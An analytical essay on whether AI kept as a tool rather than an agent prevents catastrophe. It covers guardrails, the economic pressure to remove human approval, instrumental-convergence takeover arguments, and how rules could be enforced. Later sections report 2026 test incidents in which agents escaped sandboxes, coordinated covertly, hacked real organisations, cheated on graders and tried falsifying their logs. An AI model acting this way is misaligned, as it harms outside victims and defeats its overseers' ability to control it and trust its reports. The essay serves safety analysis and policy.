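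The case for a small $C$ depends on the dispute over consequentialists. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for steering the world, but training still rewards accurate prediction, so it will favour goal-directed systems if they turn out to be better at explaining a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, though they acknowledge that finding none would not prove it.

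The sparsity argument also works better for slow manipulation than for a single terrible answer. The chatbot has to get past its guardrail ten thousand times, but one wrong estimate may be enough for disaster if someone asks for an organism that eats plastic in the oceans and releases it. Bengio and colleagues include harms that require very large errors as well as those that require many, but when few errors are needed, the multiplication that made $R$ so tiny has few factors. And if the estimate is wrong because the data contained no hint of the danger, it counts as an honest mistake, which the theorem does not cover. An honest mistake seems unlikely to kill everybody, since nothing would be working to kill the survivors, but the possibility is hard to exclude for a self-replicating design.

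Harm can build up across answers that each look acceptable. Suppose a guardrail allows any answer that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by no more than 1.01, and these effects compound. If the odds start at one in a million, a thousand answers that each multiply them by 1.01 raise them to about one in 48. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, separately from the theorem, that even the ideal predictor stays within the overall limit when its answers go through the guardrail.

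The designers must also define the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition which could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem already. They think an imperfect one is good enough here, because it is used only in the guardrail and nothing in training pushes the predictor to exploit the definition's gaps. This is plausible if the predictor really has no goals, but a user or an agent might still look for gaps and exploit them.

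The theorem does not cover users, so access will still need restrictions. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a public version would need only two. Users would have to ask about facts, and they could not ask what a person with certain skills would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Another copy of the system would screen out dangerous questions.

A safe predictor can also be made part of an agent, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent this. A few lines of ordinary code, much like the "master" program that Tallinn imagined, would be enough to build one. The agent would pursue whatever goal the programmer typed, even if every answer from the predictor were honest, and an accurate predictor would make the agent more effective. The guardrail could block harmful steps, but a programmer who has the weights can leave it out. LawZero is researching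 agents built on the predictor, with the guardrail in place.

### A smaller alignment problem

A system with no goals isn't aligned in the strict sense, since it doesn't try to do what anybody wants. But if LawZero succeeds, it will have avoided some of the hardest parts of alignment. Nobody would have to write down human values in full or ensure that an AI keeps the same goals as it becomes more capable. A definition of catastrophic harm good enough for a guardrail should be much easier to write than a complete account of what people want.

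Developers still have to make sure that training produces the system they intended, not one that merely behaves like it in tests. The system has to understand what its users are asking, and its reports must reflect what it has worked out, even about matters that people can't check. These are standard problems in alignment research. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that building a safe planning tool would take largely the same skills and insights as building a safe agent. He probably overstated the overlap. The work on Scientist AI gives good reasons to think that honest prediction is easier to achieve than good intentions, because predictions can be checked against past data.

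Calling a system a tool therefore doesn't establish Premise 1. The premise might be true of a tool built to have no stake in the effects of its answers, but nobody has yet demonstrated a superhuman system of that kind. Access restrictions can't make up for that, because a vetted, well-intentioned user who asks for a cure receives the same answer as anyone else.

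## Will developers and users keep to tools?

Even if LawZero's predictor has no goals, anyone who runs it can put it in a loop that carries out its recommendations. Premise 4 is that nobody turns a tool into an agent like this or builds an agent instead. Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to build such a loop. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) argued that the temptation would be constant, even for reasonable people, because agents get more done and learn better.

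### The price of a person's approval

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Let $h$ be the share of the original time that a person spends checking and approving, and let $a$ be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a}$$

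A ten-hour job that includes one hour of approval has $h = 0.1$. An AI that works a hundred times faster than a person does the other nine hours' work in 5.4 minutes, but the person still needs an hour for the approval. The job then takes 65.4 minutes, which is 9.2 times faster. If the AI also handled the approval at the same speed, the job would take six minutes.

| Share of time spent on approval | Speed-up if a = 10 | Speed-up if a = 100 | Speed-up if a = 1,000 |
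|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up $S$ can't exceed $1/h$. If a firm hands the approvals to the AI too, it speeds up by a further factor of $a/S = ah + 1 - h$. For $h = 0.1$, this factor is 1.9 when $a$ is 10 and about 101 when $a$ is 1,000. The incentive to drop the person therefore grows almost in proportion to the AI's speed. A firm that accepts losing about half the possible speed to keep human approval may not accept losing 99 per cent.

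Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed of trading, and fully automated rivals would get to the best trades first. Once the machine is good enough, the person also adds errors, as Gwern describes happening in chess tournaments where people played with computers' help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

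Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but many firms care more about how many jobs they finish. A firm that isn't racing anyone can hire ten reviewers for ten jobs, so approval adds to its wage bill but doesn't lose it customers. Reviewers can also check less. If the reviewer in the ten-hour job checks only the riskiest tenth of the steps, her hour shrinks to six minutes and the speed-up rises from 9.2 to about 53, but the AI then carries out nine steps in ten without her approval.

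Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the pressure for speed applies mainly to tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and an AI able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. Slow deliberation can also prepare for a fast response, as with US nuclear strategy, which has been revised over decades but provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority because giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

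That is a good reason to doubt that a president would give an AI control of a war. But it isn't enough to defend premise 4, because the tactical systems that Drexler expects AI to control are already agents.

### Learning by choosing

Gwern puts more weight on his other argument, that a system able to choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

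Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a protein unfolds, to within a tenth of a degree. A fixed plan that tests every tenth of a degree needs a thousand tests. A program that picks each test after seeing the previous result needs ten, because it can start at 50 degrees, see whether the protein has unfolded, and halve the remaining range each time. Real experiments are noisier and the reduction is usually smaller, but Gwern cites gains of 50 per cent or more from designs that concentrate on the measurements that are hardest to make precisely.

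His best-known case is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in the records. Experts also don't make the worst mistakes, so a program trained only on their games may not learn how to answer a terrible move.

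These examples involve very different amounts of power over the world. The chemist's program picks a temperature, and AlphaGo places stones on a simulated board. Gwern also counts attention, a neural network's mechanism for selecting which parts of its input to focus on, as a kind of action. By that standard, almost every modern language model was an agent before anyone connected it to anything, so the word "agent" no longer distinguishes the systems that people worry about. A developer who wants a tool as strong as AlphaGo can train it through self-play, freeze its weights, and have it display moves for a person to consider. The argument therefore applies more to how developers will train their systems than to which products they will release. It applies to products mainly where a system can learn a job only by doing it, as may be true of running a company.

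LawZero's training rule forbids any feedback from the effects of the system's answers. If Gwern is right that such feedback makes systems smarter, a predictor trained without it will tend to fall behind competitors that use it.

YouTube's experience suggests how valuable the feedback can be. It used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a reinforcement learning method that accounts for how each recommendation affects later viewing. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still see a list of suggestions they can ignore, but YouTube now chooses those suggestions partly for their effect on viewers. It made the change for ordinary commercial reasons.

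Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is no longer purely a tool. He assumes that Google constantly tests variants on its users, keeps the ones that increase use, and learns how drivers react from traffic data. If so, the route calculation may be a tool, but Google and the software together pursue greater use and advertising revenue. He infers this from how Google generally develops products and gives no evidence that it selects routes this way.

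### Is an agent always at least as good?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do everything a tool can. Where acting helps, it can do better. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reports available to a tool, $\mathcal{A}$ is the larger set of options available to an agent, and $U$ is the value of each option to the user, then

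$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} U(a) \;\ge\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} U(r) \qquad \text{because } \mathcal{R} \subseteq \mathcal{A}$$

The inequality is correct, since adding options can't lower the maximum. Gwern says a real agent benefits from the extra options only if it has enough data to learn when to stop acting and operates long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring. He also allows that the two sides might be equal, in which case agents would be no more intelligent than tools.

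The proof also assumes, though he doesn't say so, that somebody has solved alignment. It compares options by their value to the user, but a trained system chooses by whatever score it has learned. Extra options are guaranteed not to hurt the user only if the agent's goals match the user's. Suppose the tool's best report is worth 5 to the user, and the agent has one extra option that it scores at 9 but that is worth -100 to the user. The agent takes that option, and the user ends up 105 worse off than with the tool.

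As long as agents are unreliable, buyers who would suffer from their mistakes have a selfish reason to prefer tools, which slightly supports the substitution claim. But that reason is weak for rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people, and extinction is the extreme case. A firm that gains a tenfold speed-up from an agent and bears almost none of the expected harm will find the agent worth using, even if the total expected harm to everyone outweighs the benefits.

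### General ability without a general agent

Drexler made the most developed case that people won't need general agents. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it has no further goal once it has produced the translation. One of the services develops new services by interpreting a request, proposing designs, and building and testing them. The collection can therefore learn to do any task, even though no single service has broad goals.

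He also answers the argument from delay by distinguishing participation in AI research, which can slow it down, from guiding and monitoring it. People can set the objectives, judge the results and watch for danger without holding up the work to approve each experiment. In engineering design, he argues, the client's involvement is part of what she pays for. Someone commissioning a bridge wants to see alternatives and be able to change her mind, and an AI that skipped this to save time would finish sooner but build the wrong bridge.

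Bostrom had raised an objection to this view five years earlier, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. He argued that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and that many of the tasks would change before the project was finished. Software that learned new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, and he thought it would need general intelligence. Drexler's service for developing services addresses the practical half of the objection, because people would no longer have to write each program. Drexler accepts that a system able to learn any new job on request must still be very general, but denies that it must also be an agent with open-ended goals of its own.

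A different objection is that one general system may work better than many specialised ones. Rohin Shah, who summarised *Reframing Superintelligence* for LessWrong, drew this lesson from deep learning, where vision and language systems trained as a whole had overtaken those assembled from parts. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

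General models did arrive, in large part because of cost. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after Drexler's report, illustrates this with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks cost only about $2 trillion. The post concludes that a few companies will supply the models behind most services. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler extends his framework to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of systems of services.

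The change matters a great deal for premise 4. If each service were trained separately, nobody could turn a translation service into an agent that runs a company, because it would never have learned how. A general model with a translation prompt already has those skills. A few suppliers are easier to supervise than thousands, but each of them sells a product that is much easier to turn into an agent.

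Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, had already asked in the comments on Shah's summary why somebody wouldn't assemble the services into an agent as soon as they could, or use them to design one. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent couldn't do much more than the services could. Dai replied that there would then be no need for the special defences against agents that Drexler describes at length. Dai gave the example of a planning service asked for a way to cure cancer. The service normally writes its plan for a person to read, but a user in a hurry could remove that requirement and have machines carry out the plan directly, including any step a reader would have rejected. Shah agreed that a plan might contain such steps. He felt they would be easier to deal with in a plan than inside an agent, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

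Drexler doesn't defend premise 4. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many want to. He claims that society doesn't need such agents, and that services could help to contain any that are built anyway. Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, doubted that the incentive to build agents would be weak. He wrote that if a service that hands its plans to a person is less effective than an agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent.

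### From chatbots to agents

In April 2023, JP Addison judged in the forum thread *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* that both the tool camp and the agent camp had been fairly wrong. Language models were far more general than the tool camp had expected, yet they were also "extremely non-agentic". He had thought a system would need agency to become so general. Another participant in the thread predicted that agents were coming. The participant said this prediction would be very wrong if the leading systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, without taking long series of actions or learning on the job, and nobody had coordinated to hold agents back.

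The part about long series of actions took less than five years. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A full 20 per cent cut would still leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes, nearly fifty times GPT-4's figure. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

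A time horizon measures what a model can do in a scaffold, but not how often people put it in one. The 50% success rate it uses is also too low for most businesses. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described current systems as tools that respond to individual prompts. They expected economic incentives to favour agents, but they based this on what users want and didn't measure it.

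McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That would be a very fast change, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company that uses AI to build AI is far from typical.

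Other evidence suggests that agents deliver less than these figures imply. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

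Amdahl's law may explain some of the disappointment. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the law would give a 30 per cent gain when coding made up about 36 per cent of the work. This is only a rough fit, because coding activity isn't the same as coding speed. But it does suggest that the remaining human steps have become the bottleneck, and a firm under pressure will want to automate those next.

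So adoption has been slower than the benchmarks suggest, and people still supervise much of what agents do, largely because agents still make mistakes. This gives premise 4 little support, since developers are working hard to remove the mistakes. The premise also requires that nobody builds agents, but two-fifths of the largest companies are already expanding their use of them.

Developers can pull back from agents, at least briefly. In September 2026, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Tool use here means letting a model operate other programs, so a model without it is closer to a tool in Karnofsky's sense.) This is the best evidence that a leading company will stop running its models as agents when it is alarmed enough. But OpenAI acted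 only after the incident and described the measure as a pause.

### Whom the rule would have to bind

The access restrictions discussed so far are meant to separate people who would misuse AI from people who wouldn't, but Premise 4 requires restricting everyone. Vetting would have cleared the system administrator who put a model in a scaffold to free some disk space, because he had no bad intentions. An honest company has more reason than a terrorist to automate its approvals, because its customers are impatient.

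Restricting access could make deliberate catastrophe unlikely without preventing tools from being turned into agents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose only a thousand vetted organisations can use a powerful tool. If each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of deliberately causing a catastrophe, the total annual risk is about one in ten thousand. But if each also has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting the tool act without approval, the chance that all thousand refrain for a year is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Most of the resulting agents would probably be harmless because they would be doing ordinary work. Safety would still depend on how those agents behave, which restricting access was supposed to avoid.

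Competition also makes voluntary restraint difficult. In the ten-hour job example, a firm that keeps its approval hour speeds up 9.2 times, while a rival that drops it speeds up 100 times. Both might prefer that everyone keep the hour, but neither can keep it alone without falling behind. A national rule that binds every firm removes that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against firms abroad.

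Such a rule would have to say what counts as an agent, which is hard because, as Drexler notes, no bright line separates agents from other AI systems. If the rule allowed only twenty actions without approval, for instance, users could end each session after the twentieth action and pass the notes to a new one. A rule could instead name actions that always need a person's approval, such as spending money, running code on other people's machines or ordering DNA. This would be easier to apply but would permit long chains of small steps that nobody had thought to list. OpenAI said that its own pause covered tool use "defined broadly", and a regulator would probably have to write its rule just as broadly.

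### What an inspector could see

Enforcement depends on what leaves a record, and some records are more informative than others. The amount of computing power used in training is relatively easy to check, but it is little help in telling whether a model is used as a tool or an agent, because the same general model can serve as either.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How someone could get around it |
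|---|---|---|
| Training tasks that reward long chains of actions | The developer | Train in secret, or leave the agent training to a customer |
| Requests that arrive at machine speed and contain the results of earlier commands | The company that hosts the model | Add delays, or run the model elsewhere |
| Permissions to run code, send messages or make payments | Whoever operates the systems that the AI would act on | Give the AI a person's login |
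| Logs of who approved each step, and how quickly | The user's organisation | Approve everything without reading it |

Training records are the best place to start, because few companies train leading models and an inspector can ask each one which tasks it rewards. Inspectors would need access to these companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Inspectors could also ask how a developer chooses between versions of a product. If it keeps whichever version changes users' behaviour most, as YouTube in effect does with its recommendations, it is selecting for influence even if the product only displays suggestions.

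Approval logs are easy to collect, but they can make supervision look more careful than it is. If an agent proposes 2,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, its supervisor has about 14 seconds for each. Gwern reports signs that the same pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions without real scrutiny. An inspector could test for this by planting steps that are plainly wrong and counting how many the supervisor stops. If the supervisor approves most of them, they aren't exercising control, and the system is an agent in practice.

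One participant in the 2023 thread said that if an AI laboratory doesn't turn its model into an agent, people on the internet will quickly do it themselves. Hosting companies can see when a model is running in a loop on their servers, though privacy agreements may stop them from reading the contents. But people can run an open-weight model without a hosting company. An inspector could then find the agent only when it deals with an outside business, such as a bank, a cloud provider or a laboratory that takes orders by email. Those businesses could require proof that a person approved each request, but they would have to require it of every customer, because an order an agent places through a person's account looks like any other.

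## What if trusted people run an AI that does not do what they intend?

Access rules determine who may start an AI system, but they don't affect what it does once it is running. A company can check an engineer's identity, her employer and the purpose of her work, and still not know whether the agent she starts will do what she asked. The earlier risk model includes the danger that it won't as $m$, the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe unprompted.

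Developers can also restrict the AI itself, by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer from which it should not be able to affect anything outside. Even if they trust every member of staff, they need the sandbox because the agent might do something they don't want. So anyone who adds sandboxes to a plan for keeping AI away from malicious people accepts that those people aren't the only danger.

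### From a wrong goal to lost control

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the usual argument that a misaligned AI could take control from humanity. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds an agent that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work and can affect the physical world, at least indirectly.
2. Its goals differ from the ones its designers intended.
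3. Power and resources would help it to achieve its goals, because they help with almost any goal.
4. It is capable enough to take control from humanity if it tries.
5. It therefore has a good reason to take control, and does so.
6. People lose their say over the future, and may die out.

The argument depends mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for many different goals. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this claim its best-known form. Agents built to prove theorems, sell shoes and clean up a river have little in common, but each could do more with extra money and computers, and none could finish its work if somebody switched it off. On this view, an AI could seek power without hating people or being programmed to want power.

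An example shows why the claim might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path to a hall with 99 others. If the agent is equally likely to want any of the hundred rooms, it should go right in 99 cases out of 100. Power is like the hall because it keeps more outcomes within reach. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a similar mathematical result by Turner and colleagues (2019), that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions.

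The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the agent's goal is random, whereas developers choose their training to favour some goals over others. The second is that the right-hand path requires no effort or resources, but overpowering eight billion people would require both.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that their argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also assume that the AI is an agent with goals, so the argument doesn't apply to a strict tool of the kind Karnofsky described.

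### Is extreme power worth its cost?

One objection, from a 2024 paper by Sharadin, is that extreme power is seldom worth pursuing. An agent has reason to seek an enormous amount of power only if it would serve the agent's goal better than a moderate amount. Specialised work may also serve the goal better than power does. For example, a theorem prover probably gains more from a new lemma than from a power station. Trying to disempower humanity also has downsides, including the consequences of failure.

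The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let $v_0$ be how much the agent expects to achieve if it stays within the limits people set, $v_1$ how much it would achieve after taking control, and $v_f$ how much it would achieve after trying and failing. If its chance of success is $p$, trying is the better choice when $p v_1 + (1-p) v_f$ is greater than $v_0$, which means

$$p > \frac{v_0 - v_f}{v_1 - v_f}$$

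Suppose an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal by taking control, and none if it tried and failed, because people would shut it down. An agent asked to design one bridge by Friday might expect to achieve 99 units without a takeover, so it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to attempt one. An agent asked to make as much money as possible, for ever, might expect only 1 unit from honest trade, a small fraction of what it would get by owning everything. A 2 per cent chance of success would be enough for it to attempt a takeover.

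Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give three replies. First, disempowering humanity would be easy for a sufficiently superior AI and so would take few resources, which means that $p$ in the inequality is close to 1. Second, they expect developers to build agents with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, because the incentives to do so are strong. Third, an agent that has a better method can still use a second one. People look after their health in many ways, even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

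The reply about open-ended goals is the most convincing. Many companies would buy an agent that keeps raising their profits, and that goal has no stopping point. But companies also pay for a lot of work with a deadline and a budget, like Drexler's bounded services, so developers have some choice. The strength of the reply about the downsides of seeking control depends on how far ahead of people the AI is. If it is only about as capable as they are, trying to take control would be a gamble, and Sharadin's objection holds for most goals. The objection weakens as $p$ rises, so it is weakest for systems far more capable than people, which are the ones the substitution claim is about.

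The comparison with drinking water is weaker, because drinking doesn't interfere with exercise, while an agent that tried to overpower humanity and failed would lose its chance to do anything else.

### Habits in place of a goal

The other objection is that training may not give an AI a single goal. Reinforcement learning often rewards a system for actions that worked in particular situations, so it may instead produce a large collection of habits that different contexts trigger. People are partly like this. A man who would like to be richer may still go home at six out of habit. Similarly, an AI of this kind might never seek more power, even though power would help it.

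Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system can learn to plan even if its training only reinforced successful actions, because planning can develop inside the network. Because planning is so flexible and useful, they expect any AI that outperforms people to be capable of it, and a planner will notice that power helps it achieve its goals. They add that learned habits could be dangerous even without planning, because training reinforces habits that work, and acquiring resources often works. They think many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that learned habits could lead some of them to do it.

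Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are probably right about planning, since developers deliberately train agents to complete long tasks. But an agent that plans well within a task need not have one goal that spans all its tasks. It might take a password to finish a job and have no use for it afterwards. That could still cause a lot of damage, but killing every human would take a long, coordinated effort, which would be harder for an agent driven by competing habits to sustain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems guided by habits, or by goals with clear limits, may be less inclined to seek extreme power than people sometimes assume.

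They also argue that creating a misaligned AI would be reckless even if instrumental convergence were false. Few people would find it acceptable if aliens able to destroy humanity were on their way to Earth and nobody could predict what they wanted. The analogy is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of extinction.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Until recently, evidence on these questions came mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. The agents worked in sandboxes, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they reached the internet without permission and broke into the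 systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The operators were OpenAI researchers, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying the records. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

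If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. Few agents found the message board, but more than half of those that used it joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same opportunity in the same way, so a risk estimate that treats them as independent will be badly wrong.

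In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already obtained answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would check their method and fail them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

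Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A few refused to take part. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that these agents made mistakes and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably.

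The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

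OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. If it had been, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

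### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were hacking exercises, some of which Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

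In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 put a malicious program online, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into one company's application. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

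Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says the models did what the exercise asked while holding a false belief about where they were. That explains the third case well, because the internal model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. The first case fits this explanation poorly, since Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs that affected the first company, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Its pursuit of the flag may have biased that reasoning.

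AISI, the British government's testing institute, had its own case that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gives agents open internet access and switches off some safety filters to learn what a model could do for an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

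AISI listed five possible contributing factors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they include the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online. A false claim about internet access in the instructions can't explain the behaviour in this case, though the agents may still have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI saw signs of possible deception and that the behaviour was more severe than it had expected.

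AISI's ten runs are about 8 per cent of its total, while Anthropic's six are about one in 23,500 of its runs. The institutions ran different exercises under different conditions, so the gap is weak evidence about the models. But it shows that a rate from one set of tests is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

### What came out later

*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that OpenAI keeps updating, says the company first understood the July break-in mainly as a security issue. OpenAI now says that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks drove the intrusion.

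On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing and safeguards. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The total includes cases in which no attack succeeded. The complaint mentions incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as well as the agent whose unauthorised internet access in September led OpenAI to pause some work. OpenAI allegedly detected that agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims.

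In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. The tests caught the problem before the model's public release. Restricting access to vetted customers would not have solved it, because they also need an agent that follows their instructions. OpenAI had said in August that it was already building many of its new alignment methods into its next generation of models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was one of those models, the methods were not enough to keep it reliably within its authorised scope.

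### Faulty containment or unintended goals?

People who blame poor containment have a good deal of evidence. In each of the three disclosed test incidents, the operators had switched off or left out safeguards that ordinary users have. When OpenAI later repeated the same kind of test with ChatGPT's software and instructions, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The operators had also asked the models to hack, which is not a typical task.

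Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) support this way of thinking in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They attribute accidents to interactions between software, people and organisations, not to one faulty part. They recommend letting a model propose actions but keeping the power to authorise them outside the model, with independent checks on the most dangerous ones. Such a rule could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face at several points, though with the loss of speed that Gwern describes.

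Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some cases. If, hypothetically, one run in ten led to a break-in without the extra protection, a hundredfold cut would bring the rate to one in a thousand. A company that ran a million such tasks would still have a thousand break-ins. Other operators would need the same protection too. OpenAI expects many outside models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a well-meaning user of a downloaded model may have no monitoring.

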